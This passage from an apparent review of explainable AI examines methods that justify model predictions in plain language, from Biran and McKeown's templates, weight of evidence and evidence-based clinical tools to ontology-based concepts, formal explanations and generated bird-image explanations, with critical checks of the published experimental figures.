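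For neural networks and other complex models, Biran and McKeown suggest first fitting a linear model around the prediction, as LIME does. The roles then describe that approximation. They also acknowledge that strongly correlated features can split an important piece of evidence into parts that each look negligible, and they propose grouping such features.

### From roles to sentences

Each role has five handwritten templates that paraphrase one another. One template for normal evidence is "[feature] exhibits typical evidence in support of the prediction". The program uses a statistical model of word sequences in Wikipedia to help choose a template that fits well after the previous one. Biran and McKeown call the resulting sentences core messages.

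Definitions are secondary messages, which the program collects once for each model. It searches Wikipedia for sentences that have a feature's name as their subject. It discards sentences over a certain length and those with more than one other proper noun, because they tend to be complicated and depend on context. Some features get no definition because their names match nothing in Wikipedia.

XPLAIN used medical facts entered for a single subject. A program that searches a corpus, or body of text, can move to a new subject without anyone writing down the knowledge for it. This was the aim of Biran's doctoral thesis, *Data-Driven Solutions to Bottlenecks in Natural Language Generation* (2017), which uses one framework to generate biographies, company descriptions and justifications of predictions.

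A justification has room for only some of the definitions. The program scores each one by its overlap with the core messages, which is the number of things both mention divided by the number either mentions. If a core message mentions only credit inquiries, a definition that mentions only credit inquiries overlaps with it completely, and one that also mentions credit bureaus overlaps by half. The program also favours fewer definitions, and ones about similar kinds of things, so that the text keeps to a few themes.

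The program orders the messages with a method from *Discourse Planning with an N-gram Model of Relations* (Biran and McKeown, 2015). The method counts how often one kind of link between sentences follows another in a large collection of text, then picks the next link at random in those proportions. Two messages on the same side can have a link such as "in addition", and messages on opposite sides can have a contrasting link. Missing evidence counts against the prediction, and missing counter-evidence counts for it. The program tends to put messages about the same feature together. Half the time it uses no linking words, and each time it uses a particular phrase, it halves the chance of using that phrase again.

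The ordering method makes a modest difference to readers. In the 2015 paper, Biran and McKeown generated 500 pairs of short texts comparing two politicians, rivers, television shows or military units. Both texts in a pair contained the same four facts. Judges preferred the text ordered by the method in 41% of cases and the text with randomly chosen links in 34%.

For the loan applicant, the result might read as follows. The second sentence uses the published template, and the others imitate it. The definition is the kind the program looks for in Wikipedia.

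> The model predicts that this applicant will default. Debt-to-income ratio is typical evidence for the prediction, and recent credit inquiries are unusually strong evidence for it. A credit inquiry is a lender's request to see a person's credit record. Years in current job, which usually count against a prediction of default, have little effect here. Missed payments, which are usually important evidence of default, are absent. Months of savings are unusually strong evidence against the prediction.

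This explanation is easier to read than five scores. It mentions the clean payment record and explains what an inquiry is. The applicant could take it to the bank and ask why the bank expects someone who has never missed a payment to default.

But it does not explain why inquiries make default more likely, because a definition gives only the meaning of a term. The text also has no numbers, so the applicant cannot tell how close she came to approval.

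For a linear model, the statements about which inputs are evidence for or against the prediction are faithful, because the program derives them from the model's weights. Faithfulness does not apply to the Wikipedia definitions, which played no part in the prediction.

### The stock experiment

Biran and McKeown tested whether justifications help people decide by asking 33 people to bet on stocks. They trained a classifier on two years of daily prices for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The classifier used 23 features, such as recent returns and the price-to-earnings ratio, to predict whether a stock's price would be higher or lower after ten business days. The predictions in the experiment covered 487 companies from 7 to 21 July 2016.

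The participants, recruited online, had no special experience with investment or machine learning. The researchers hid each stock's name and showed the prediction in one of four forms: alone, with a bar chart of effects like LIME's, with a written justification, or with both. Participants chose whether to buy or avoid the stock, reported whether the information had helped, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Together they answered 1,948 questions, and the two who made the most virtual money received a bonus.

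| | Prediction alone | Graphic | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 23.85% | 28.67% | 29.1% | 32.17% |
| Precision (share of purchases that rose) | 56.57% | 63.16% | 64.57% | 68.09% |
| Recall (share of rising stocks bought) | 15.51% | 23.27% | 22.71% | 26.59% |
| Financial return | 1.71% | 2.1% | 2.79% | 2.42% |
| Agreement with the classifier | 85.22% | 81.93% | 83.98% | 81.31% |
| Said the information helped | 45.79% | 78.44% | 75.36% | 84.39% |
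| Average satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 2.54 | 3.17 | 3.21 | 3.38 |

Biran and McKeown conclude that justifications help people judge whether a prediction is correct. They report that every kind of justification significantly improved accuracy, and that text and graphic together did significantly better than the graphic alone. Text alone and the graphic alone did not differ significantly on accuracy, helpfulness or satisfaction.

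### What the published figures imply

An accuracy of 32% is very low for a choice between two options, since a coin toss would be right half the time. The explanation lies in how many stocks rose, which the paper does not report but which follows from the other figures. Participants made mistakes by avoiding stocks that rose and by buying stocks that fell. Writing both kinds of mistake in terms of precision and recall gives

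share of stocks that rose = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall × (2 − 1/precision))

In the no-justification column, this is 0.7615 / 0.964, or 79%, and the other three columns give the same figure. Anyone who bought every stock would therefore have been right 79% of the time. All four groups did far worse than this, and worse than a coin toss, because they avoided most stocks in a period when most stocks rose.

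The accuracy, precision and recall in every column match whole-number counts if each condition had 457 stocks, of which 361 rose. The paper does not explain why there would be 30 fewer stocks than predictions. With these counts, participants who saw only the prediction would have bought 99 stocks, and those who saw both kinds of justification would have bought 141.

The participants also chose badly when they did buy. About 79% of randomly selected stocks would have risen, but even in the best group only 68% of purchases rose. The participants' positive returns are hard to interpret because the paper does not give the return from buying every stock.

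Justifications improved accuracy, by 8.3 percentage points from the worst group to the best. But buying more stocks at random would also have improved it, because most stocks rose. Based on the inferred counts, about 5.3 of the 8.3 points came from buying more stocks and the other 3 from choosing them better. In a falling market, the same willingness to buy would have lowered accuracy. Biran and McKeown describe their participants as fearful investors and suspect that they often found the justification unconvincing, but the participants who bought least were those who saw no justification.

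The statistical evidence also looks weaker than reported. If one treats all the answers as independent, the inferred counts show a significant difference in accuracy only between giving no justification and giving both kinds together. A test that matched answers about the same stock might detect smaller differences. But each participant answered about 59 questions on average, so the answers were not really independent, and all concerned the same two weeks in the market.

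The agreement figures are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. If two sets of yes-or-no answers match on 85% of stocks, their accuracies can differ by at most 15 points. The classifier's reported accuracy was 58.5%, so participants who agreed with it 85% of the time should have been right at least 43% of the time, but their reported accuracy was 24%. The other three columns contain the same contradiction.

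It seems unlikely that the figures conflict because the 58.5% comes from a different set of stocks. Combined with the classifier's other published score and the 79% of stocks that rose, the 58.5% implies that the classifier predicted a rise for about 54% of stocks. This fits Biran and McKeown's report that its predictions were split almost evenly, with slightly more rises than falls. They may have counted agreement in some other way, or one of the figures may be wrong. If the 58.5% applies, participants would have done much better by simply following the classifier.

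The ratings do not depend on this arithmetic. People who saw a justification were more satisfied and more often felt that it had helped, and those who saw both kinds were the most satisfied. Their purchases also rose more often than those of people who saw only the prediction. The experiment does not show that justifications made them good judges of the classifier. It also cannot show what the Wikipedia definitions contributed, because no group saw a text without them. Any benefit of the text could have come entirely from the roles.

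### Weight of evidence

Biran and McKeown measure what is normal from the predicted class alone. A high debt ratio is normal evidence of default if defaulters usually have one, and the label doesn't show how often people who repay have one too. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a measure that compares the two groups directly. The measure comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who popularised it from 1950 onwards.

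Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, developed the idea into a full method. The weight of evidence e for a hypothesis h is

woe(h : e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

P(e | h) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. If fever is twice as common in people with flu as in people without it, the weight of fever as evidence for flu is log 2, or about 0.7. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and zero means the evidence makes no difference.

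By Bayes' rule, the same number also shows how much the evidence changes the odds:

log odds after the evidence = log odds before + weight of evidence

A fever therefore doubles the odds of flu, no matter how common flu is. If one patient in a hundred has flu, the odds rise from 1:99 to 2:99, and flu remains unlikely. People often neglect the starting odds when they judge probabilities, so Alvarez-Melis and colleagues display those odds separately from the evidence.

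The method can also compare two particular hypotheses. A doctor may want to know why a program diagnosed flu and not a cold, and the weight is then the log of how many times more likely the symptoms are with flu than with a cold. When there are many possible answers, the program rules them out in stages. It might first show the evidence for a viral disease over a bacterial one, and then for flu over other viral diseases. If each stage removes about half the remaining options, narrowing a thousand diseases down to one takes about ten stages. The program can also combine related features, such as a group of symptoms, into a single piece of evidence.

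A tutorial that accompanied the method translates the numbers into words. Evidence that changes the odds by a factor of less than 3, as the fever does, is "not worth mentioning". A factor of 3 to 10 is substantial, and a factor of 10 to 100 is strong.

The two methods appear to coincide for logistic regression, a common linear model for yes-or-no predictions. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) shows in its appendix that, under a simplifying assumption, a feature's weight of evidence is its weight in the model times its value, which is also Biran and McKeown's effect.

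The assumption fails for some features of the loan model. If long service in a job is less common among defaulters, short service must be more common among them, so the true weight of evidence must be positive for some lengths of service. But the effect of years in the job is never positive in the model, because it is a negative weight multiplied by a number that is never negative. For an applicant with one year in her job, the true weight would probably count towards default, as her SHAP score does.

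Computing the weights requires knowing how probable each piece of evidence is in each class. Some models calculate these probabilities themselves. For others, the researchers fit a second statistical model to the original model's predictions, so "defaulters" means people the original model predicts will default. The method is hard to apply to images because these probabilities are difficult to estimate for them.

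After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, ten machine learning practitioners tried the method on a model that sorted news articles into six categories. Seven struggled with the idea of starting odds, and seven accurately answered questions that required the staged explanations, such as why the model had not chosen certain categories. One compared the stages to a "story of how the prediction was made". Two answered questions wrongly after confusing negative evidence with negative values of a feature. The study had no comparison group and no lay participants, so it shows that trained people can use the method but not that it works better than SHAP.

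### Showing the evidence without the prediction

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposes a different use for evidence on both sides. He suggests that a program can help a person narrow down the options and then provide the evidence for and against whichever one the person wants to consider, without having to recommend any. He hopes that people will rely on the evidence instead of a recommendation.

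*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested this proposal on 302 lay people, using weights of evidence. Each participant judged the prices of twelve houses as low, medium or high, and the researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices but no prediction.

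Over-reliance, or following the model when it was wrong, was 74% among people who saw the prediction and 53% among those who saw the evidence for every price. The second group also made slightly better judgments on a measure that takes confidence into account, and took no longer. However, they rejected correct predictions more often (24% compared with 18%).

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. In this experiment it was right half the time, so doubting it was unusually useful. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right more than about 76% of the time, the extra rejections of correct predictions would outweigh the reduction in over-reliance.

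People also made mistakes when the evidence was misleading. In a second experiment by Le and colleagues, 95 people explained their choices, and those who saw evidence for every price used it more than the others did. One house had a high price, but all the evidence favoured a medium price, with strong evidence against a high one, and everybody chose medium.

Kornowicz (2024) got less encouraging results in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely it was that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, given 20 facts such as age, education and working hours. The program sorted SHAP scores into evidence for and against, and showed them as bar charts above a language model's description. This resembles Biran and McKeown's combination of text and graphic, but lacks their roles and definitions.

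Unlike Le and colleagues, Kornowicz included a group with no help. He scored people's estimates by their average squared error, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. People without help scored 0.200, those who saw only the model's estimate 0.173, those who saw only the evidence 0.185, and those who saw both 0.201. People who had to click to see the evidence, as Miller's proposal recommends, did worst, at 0.230. None of these differences was statistically significant, but all the groups with access to evidence took significantly longer than people without help.

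Only 57 of the 91 people in the group with buttons opened both sides of the evidence for all four strangers. People without help mentioned about three of the strangers' characteristics on average when asked afterwards how they had decided, while people in the other groups mentioned two or fewer. Kornowicz suspects the people with help had left part of the thinking to the program.

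## Drawing background knowledge from literature and knowledge bases

Suppose someone scatters plus and minus signs over a blank sheet and asks for the rule that separates them. The plus signs follow no visible pattern, and adding more points only makes the sheet look more random. When a geographer draws in the world's coastlines, it becomes obvious that every plus sign is a port city. Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera (2022) retell this example from 1992 in *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message*. In their version, a learning program has to label the points, and its accuracy rises from guesswork to 100% once it has the map.

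People need background knowledge to understand an explanation. Without it, they can't tell what a loan applicant's five credit inquiries signify, even if they are given a definition from Wikipedia. Researchers have looked for the missing knowledge in scientific papers, large databases of categories, and regularities in the training data.

Background knowledge can improve a model's predictions without making the model easier for users, such as chemists, to understand. Srinvasan and colleagues describe drug-design experiments in which researchers gave two kinds of neural network about 100 definitions of chemical structures. One kind then predicted better on 71 of 73 datasets and the other on 63.

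### Searching for clinical trials

*Clinical Evidence Engine* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a prototype that searches clinical trial reports for evidence relevant to a particular patient. Doctors have only two or three minutes for such a search, and ordinary tools handle their questions badly. PubMed, the search engine most doctors use for medical research, returned nothing when the researchers entered a full question about two antiseptics and the risk of catheter infections.

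The engine accepts questions of up to 512 words. In one scenario, doctors have decided on hormone treatment for a man with locally advanced prostate cancer, and they ask whether adding radiotherapy would improve his chance of survival. The engine pairs the question with each trial summary in its collection, and a language model estimates the probability that the two match. The engine ranks the trials by this probability. A second model then marks the words in each summary that describe the patients, the treatments compared and the outcomes.

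The top result is a trial that compared these two treatments in men with this stage of cancer. The marked words let a doctor see quickly whether the trial's patients resemble her own. They also show what the trial measured, including overall survival and bowel side effects, but not which treatment did better, so she still has to read the summary for that.

Hou and colleagues had no collection of real questions for training or testing, so they made artificial ones by joining phrases that annotators had marked in 4,991 trial summaries. The engine correctly judged whether a question and a summary belonged together in 99.44% of cases, compared with 95.35% for keyword matching. The test was easy because each question consisted of words copied from its own summary.

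Half the test pairs were also genuine matches, whereas in a real search almost every summary is irrelevant. In one run, the engine wrongly accepted 24 of 3,964 mismatched pairs. At that rate, it would accept about 30 irrelevant summaries for each question when searching the full collection. The right trial might still rank first, but Hou and colleagues could not measure ranking quality because no suitable data existed.

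### A search that assumes the answer

Hou and colleagues also imagine using the engine to check another program's prediction. A nurse practitioner in a small rural hospital is assessing a 15-month-old girl for autism. Two standard assessments indicate autism, and a program that analyses a video of the girl with her family gives a 54% probability of autism. But the girl is securely attached to her parents, which the nurse would not expect of an autistic child.

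The engine uses the girl's records to generate a query that mentions her disruptive behaviour, her attachment to her parents and "Autism Spectrum Disorder". The top result is a trial of a play programme for autistic children and their parents. A sentence in its summary describes autistic children's attachment behaviour as strikingly similar to that of other children, and Hou and colleagues conclude that this sentence confirms the diagnosis.

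If secure attachment is equally common in children with and without autism, its weight of evidence is log 1, or zero. The nurse learns that she should ignore the attachment, which removes her objection to the diagnosis but gives her no new reason to believe it. Because the query named autism, the engine favoured trials of children who already had the diagnosis over studies of other conditions that might explain the girl's behaviour.

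The trial also provides no information about the video program, which combines eight models and could have responded to almost anything in the recording. This is the main objection to justifying predictions with outside sources. Published evidence can show that a conclusion is reasonable without showing that the model reached it for that reason, and people who look for supporting evidence usually find some.

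One reply is that the nurse has to decide about the girl, not the program. Hou and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians distrusted some predictions even when they fully understood how a program had produced them. The clinicians wanted to know whether a leading medical journal had published the tool. A nurse in this position may reasonably prefer good evidence about autism to an accurate account of eight models.

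That reply works only if the search could have found evidence against the prediction. Anyone who looked up asthma in the medical literature would have had good reason to doubt the pneumonia model's low-risk predictions for asthmatics. But a search for reasons why a particular asthmatic was at low risk might have found something reassuring, such as the patient's youth.

But someone had to know that the model counted asthma in the patient's favour before they could run the useful search. A doctor can check a conclusion against the literature without knowing anything about the model, but to check the model's reasons she needs a faithful account of them, such as the curves in the pneumonia model.

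### How clinicians check each other's suggestions

In *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023), Qian Yang and colleagues describe a tool they designed that can also show evidence against a suggestion. They first studied how clinicians check each other's suggestions. According to a press release on Newswise, they interviewed nine doctors from a range of specialties and three clinical librarians. When doctors disagreed about what to do, they looked for published research and case studies, and considered each study's quality and how closely it applied to their patient.

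The researchers' prototype imitates this process. It displays the patient's history and test results, the program's suggested diagnosis or treatment, and a list of relevant studies with a short summary of each. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, found and summarised the studies. The evidence is meant to show how well supported the suggestion is and whether it applies to the patient. For example, a doctor might learn that a drug worked well in trials, but that none of the trials included anyone as old as her patient.

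Clinicians from three disease areas tried the prototype. In interviews, they described the evidence as intuitive and easy to understand, and they preferred it to an explanation of the program's inner workings. Yang believes that "a doctor's primary job is not to learn how AI works". The study also found a risk that clinicians would lose some of their skills by depending on the tool. The clinicians' preferences are a good reason to develop the idea further, but they don't show that the evidence helped anyone reject a wrong suggestion.

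Other results suggest that showing evidence may not be enough. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024) reports an experiment with 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Physicians saw a model's predictions alongside the results of a simulated clinical trial. After also seeing information about the model's quality, they rated it as more reliable, but most could not describe the validation procedures they had just reviewed. Hussain concludes that clinicians may over-rely on a model even with tools designed to help them appraise it.

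More evidence can also increase trust without improving judgment. OpenTrain, a website that summarises research, describes a randomised trial in which 356 clinicians rated their trust in treatment recommendations from an AI system. When the system split each recommendation into claims and linked each one to a medical guideline, the share of clinicians who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. More traditional explanations had smaller effects. But the increase in trust doesn't show whether the links helped clinicians tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

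The same uncertainty applies to OpenEvidence, a service that answers doctors' questions from journals and guidelines. According to Sermo, a physicians' network, early evaluations found that its answers tend to back up doctors' own judgment. This could be because the doctors were right, or because the searches mostly found support for whatever they had in mind.

### Combining attribution scores with medical knowledge

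*NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) uses retrieved knowledge to explain its model's attribution scores. The system uses 18 features from the first day of intensive care, such as age, blood pressure and urine output, to predict whether a patient with acute heart failure will die in hospital.

To explain a prediction, the system collects the SHAP scores and compares each measurement with a threshold from the medical literature. For instance, an oxygen saturation of 91% or below counts as abnormal. The system also retrieves the patient's clinical notes and relevant entries from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that arranges terms from general to specific. A language model then writes an explanation from this material, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

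In a published example, the explanation links raised urea in the blood and low urine output to heart and kidney trouble, and low oxygen to probable fluid in the lungs. SHAP can show only that these measurements raised the predicted risk. The medical explanation of why they matter came from other sources, and it could be medically correct even if the model used the measurements as signs of something else. The system puts the model's main features, the medical facts and the patient's notes in separate sections, but its final paragraph merges them. A doctor who reads only that paragraph cannot tell which statements are about the model.

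With SNOMED CT, the best model's chance of giving a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived also rose from 73% to 77%. But much of this knowledge entered the model as 32 numbers that encode a patient's diagnoses. Readers could not interpret these numbers, so the researchers combined them into a single item in the explanation. At the cutoff they used, the same model identified only 18% of the patients who died, so a well-written explanation could easily accompany a wrong prediction.

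The researchers compared their explanations with SHAP scores written out as text. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Criterion | SHAP scores as text | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sense-making | 0.270 | 0.793 |

A language model produced these ratings. No clinician took part, although the researchers plan to involve clinicians next. The largest difference was in sense-making, but its definition included constructing an interpretive narrative, which a list of scores cannot do. The two were almost equal on faithfulness. The researchers generated the explanation 30 times from the same patient data, so the averages show how consistent the writing was, not how well the system would explain other cases.

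Despite retrieval and explicit rules, the language model added medical information that was in none of its sources. The researchers also tried a smaller model, which sometimes stated that a patient was receiving the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine when the data showed otherwise. A doctor could catch that mistake by looking at the chart, but an invented link between two real measurements would be harder to notice.

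### Finding a category that fits the examples

SNOMED CT is an ontology, which is a formal list of concepts and the relationships between them, such as "every port city is a city". Concept induction uses an ontology to do roughly what the geographer did with the map. The program receives examples that have a label, examples that lack it, and an ontology that covers both. It then searches for a description that fits all the examples with the label and none of the others.

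Suppose the plus signs are Barcelona, Marseille and Genoa, and the minus signs are Madrid, Munich and Milan. "City" is too broad because it describes all six. "Spanish port city" is too narrow because it leaves out Marseille and Genoa. "Port city" fits because it describes all the plus signs and none of the minus signs.

In 2017, Sarker and colleagues proposed explaining neural networks by searching an ontology, a hierarchy of concepts, for a concept that fits one set of examples but not another. The first set can be inputs that a network labels the same way, or inputs that strongly activate one of its units, the simple calculations that make up the network. If a unit responds to pictures of ovens, sinks and refrigerators but not to pictures of beds and sofas, the search might return "kitchen equipment". Wikipedia's categories can serve as the ontology because broad categories contain narrower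 ones. They cover many subjects, but volunteers created them for browsing, so a page may belong to a category that is only related to its subject.

The objection about the model's real reasons applies here too, because several descriptions can fit the same examples. "Mediterranean city" fits the three plus signs and excludes the three minus signs just as well as "port city" does. Finding out which description matches the network requires trying new examples. Rotterdam, for instance, is a port but not on the Mediterranean. If the network classified it as a minus, "port city" would be a plausible but unfaithful description.

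*Semantic Explanations of Predictions* (Lécué and Wu, 2018) uses ontologies to explain single predictions. Its example is a model that predicts whether a patient will live at least five years after breast cancer surgery. The model uses the patient's age, the year of the operation, and the number of cancerous lymph nodes under the arm. The data come from 306 patients whom a Chicago hospital treated between 1958 and 1970. The model predicts survival for one patient who had surgery in 1964 at age 30 and had one cancerous node.

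The method first selects past patients from each of the two predicted groups, including some who resemble this patient and others who lie along the boundary where the prediction changes. It then replaces their ages, dates and node counts with concepts from an ontology and removes from the survivors' list any concept that also describes the other group. For example, if the survivors were graduate students and the others were doctoral students, this step would leave "master's students".

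For the breast cancer patient, the method removes the concepts "operation in the 1960s" and "no cancerous nodes" because they describe patients in both groups. This leaves only "the Silent Generation", which Lécué and Wu define as people born between 1925 and 1941. The contrasting concept for the other group is the older "G.I. Generation".

Both names may be familiar, but neither gives a medical reason. The model's inputs include age and year, not generation. By the researchers' dates, a patient who was 35 in 1963 belongs to the Silent Generation and one who was 35 in 1958 does not, but there is no reason to think the model treats them differently. A doctor would also want to know about the cancerous node, since it shows that the disease has started to spread. Lécué and Wu did not test the explanation on readers.

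Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that when a reader can find fault with an explanation, this is a practical sign that it uses terms the reader understands. They describe a program that predicted Covid-19 from chest X-rays and explained its predictions using findings that radiologists look for, such as an enlarged heart. A senior radiologist judged 13 of 30 explanations incomplete or incorrect, including all five that came with predictions he thought wrong. He objected that one explanation had missed a cloudy area in the upper right lung.

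### Rules that shorten an answer

Background knowledge can also show which parts of an explanation are unnecessary. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) applies it to formal explanations. Unlike LIME's approximations, a formal explanation uses logic to prove that a set of features guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Removing any feature from the set would lose the guarantee.

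The drawback is length. The proof has to cover every combination of values, including impossible ones such as an unmarried husband, so the answer may need extra features just to exclude them. Yu and colleagues therefore require the guarantee to hold only for people who obey a set of background rules. A chosen set of features is then a valid answer if, for every possible input x,

(x has this person's values on the chosen features, and x obeys the rules) → model(x) = this prediction

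One of their examples is a small model that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. It works through three steps in order:

1. If the person is married, predict high income.
2. Otherwise, if the person is male and not a husband, predict low income.
3. Otherwise, predict high income.

For a separated man whose census record lists him as "not in family", the model predicts a low income at the second step. Without background rules, the explanation needs three features: he is separated, male and not in a family. If it left out his marital status, he could be married, in which case the first step would predict a high income.

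If we add the rule that men who are not in a family are always separated, his marital status follows from the other two features, so the answer shortens to "male and not in a family".

By contrast, background rules tend to make answers to "why not?" longer. Without them, the answer could be that the man would have got the other prediction if he had been married. But one rule excludes married men who are not in a family. If another requires husbands to be married, his marital status and family relationship have to change together. The longer answer is better because it describes a person who could exist.

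The program finds such rules by treating each feature in turn as the thing to predict and collecting if-then statements that have no exceptions in the data. This can produce false rules. The example's data contain only six people, and the only man outside a family is separated. Many such men are single or widowed. The shorter answer would still hold under the weaker and more believable rule that these men are not married.

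On larger datasets, the rules were right for more than 99% of new cases on average, but the program found about 2,000 rules per dataset. If each of 2,000 rules failed for 1% of people, the average person would be an exception to 20 of them. Yu and colleagues' program can therefore list the rules behind a particular answer. It removes the rules one by one, checks whether the guarantee still holds, and keeps only those that the guarantee depends on. A reader can then reject the answer if one of these rules is wrong.

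The rules shortened answers considerably. The table shows the average number of features in the shortest answers for three of the datasets. The decision list is a larger version of the three-step model above.

| Data and model | "Why?" without rules | "Why?" with rules | "Why not?" without rules | "Why not?" with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, decision list | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Census, neural network | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
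| Lending, neural network | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| Reoffending, decision list | 9.51 | 5.58 | 1.00 | 1.23 |

Yu and colleagues assume that shorter answers are easier to understand. Three features would fall within the one to three reasons Molnar recommends for a general audience.

A shortened formal answer is still a proven statement about the model if the rules are true, unlike a clinical trial found by a search engine. But it can leave out a feature that the model uses. The three-step model first checks whether someone is married, yet the shortened answer for the separated man doesn't mention marriage. Such an omission could matter more in lending. Suppose a bank's model used both sex and family relationship, and every husband in its data was male. An answer that listed "husband" would not need to list "male", so an applicant could read a correct explanation without learning that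 the model had used sex. A regulator looking for discrimination would need the longer answer.

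## Learning to justify from captions and human-written reasons

A loan model's features already have names, so a program can look up "credit inquiry" in Wikipedia or find a rule about marital status. But an image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of colour values, and no reference work explains why one of those values should suggest a particular species of bird. To explain image predictions in familiar terms, researchers from 2016 trained networks on sentences that people had written about similar pictures, and had the networks write new ones.

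### Description, definition and explanation

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a network to finish sentences such as "This is a western grebe because". Like Biran and McKeown, whose earlier work they cite, they wanted justifications such as "because it has red eyes" rather than "because filter 2 has a high activation", which describes the classifier's workings in terms only a specialist could use.

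Their photographs came from a standard research collection of 11,788 images of 200 North American bird species. Other researchers had gathered five captions for each image, with details such as a cone-shaped beak or a black patch on the face. The captions were not meant to explain why a bird belonged to its species, although some mentioned a feature that sets the species apart.

An explanation of why a photograph shows a western grebe has to name features that distinguish the species and are visible in that photograph. A description, such as a caption, depends only on the picture. "A large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" is true of the grebe but would also fit a Laysan albatross. A definition depends only on the species, so every photograph of a western grebe gets the same sentence, even if the bird has turned its head away. The researchers' example of an explanation mentions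 a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and a red eye, of which the red eye rules out the albatross.

### The training objective

The system's classifier, which identifies the correct species in 84% of photographs, produces a numerical summary of the image and a predicted species. A second network then generates the sentence one word at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, based on the image, the species and the words so far, and draws the next word from those probabilities.

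Training has two aims. The first is to predict the words of the human captions:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(next word | words so far, image, species)

The sum runs over every word of the N captions in a training batch. If the word after "a red" in a caption is "eye" and the network gave "eye" a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it would add 2.3. Hendricks and colleagues call this the relevance loss because it rewards sentences that fit the picture.

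A network can do well on this loss with safe phrases such as "a black bird with a pointy beak", which fit dozens of species. The second aim is therefore to write sentences from which someone could identify the species. A separate network, trained on the human captions, reads a finished sentence without seeing the photograph and estimates the probability of each species. The probability it gives to the correct species is the reward, R. Training minimises

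L − λ × (average R over the sentences the network might write)

where λ sets how much the reward counts.

The reward has to apply to whole sentences, because "black" and "red eye" each describe many birds, but an all-black bird with a bright red eye is probably a bronzed cowbird. To produce a whole sentence to score, the network has to draw each word, which interferes with training. Networks learn by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would change the objective. This calculation does not work through a drawn word, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the word the same and occasionally replaces it with another. Averaging over every possible sentence would avoid the draw, but there are far too many sentences.

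Hendricks and colleagues used a technique from reinforcement learning called REINFORCE, which relies on the identity

gradient of average R = average of [R × gradient of log p(sentence)]

The network samples a sentence, receives a reward for it, and adjusts its weights to make that sentence more probable, in proportion to the reward. A sentence with a reward of 0.6 is reinforced 12 times as strongly as one with a reward of 0.05. Because the probabilities of all sentences must add up to one, the vague sentences gradually become less probable.

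The network that assigns the reward identified the species from only 22% of human captions it had not seen before, perhaps because captions like "a white bird with grey wings" fit too many species. Random guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time, however, and the reward signal was strong enough to change the generated text.

### What the scores and the bird-watchers showed

Hendricks and colleagues trained five versions of their model to see what each component contributed. METEOR and CIDEr measure how closely a sentence matches the human captions of the same photograph, and CIDEr gives extra weight to rare phrases. Species similarity measures how closely the sentence matches all the captions of the correct species. Species rank is the correct species' average position when all 200 species are ranked by how closely their captions match the sentence.

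| Version | METEOR | CIDEr | Species similarity | Species rank (of 200) | Bird-watchers' rank (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species only (definition) | 27.9 | 43.8 | 42.6 | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Photo only (description) | 27.7 | 42.0 | 35.3 | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Photo and species | 28.1 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 17.7 | 2.97 |
| Photo and reward | 28.8 | 51.9 | 43.6 | 19.8 | 3.22 |
| Photo, species and reward | 29.2 | 56.7 | 52.3 | 13.1 | 2.78 |

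The full version did best on every measure. Adding the reward improved the match with both the photograph's own captions and the species, which suggests that people often mention distinctive features when they describe a bird.

The last column comes from two experienced bird-watchers, who ranked the five sentences for each of 91 photographs by how well they explained the classification. Random ranking would give every version an average of 3, so the full version's 2.78 is a small advantage. The definitions, which the network wrote without using the photograph, came second. The version with the reward but no species came last, despite having the second-best CIDEr score. With only two judges and narrow gaps, the ranking is weak evidence that the full version explains better. It also shows that the automatic scores are a poor substitute for an expert's opinion.

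### Typical features that are not in the picture

A network that is given the species can generate a convincing sentence by repeating what people usually say about that species. The definitions do this, giving every downy woodpecker a red spot on its head, though the bird in one test photograph has none. The full version left the spot out for that bird, but in other cases the species influenced the sentence more strongly. When Hendricks and colleagues gave the network a photograph of a Baltimore oriole labeled as a painted bunting, it generated a description of a "colorful bird with a red belly green head and a yellow throat".

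The justification for a correct label could also include false details. *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2017) shows a photograph that the network correctly labelled as a pigeon guillemot but justified partly by the bird's orange beak, although the beak in the photograph is black.

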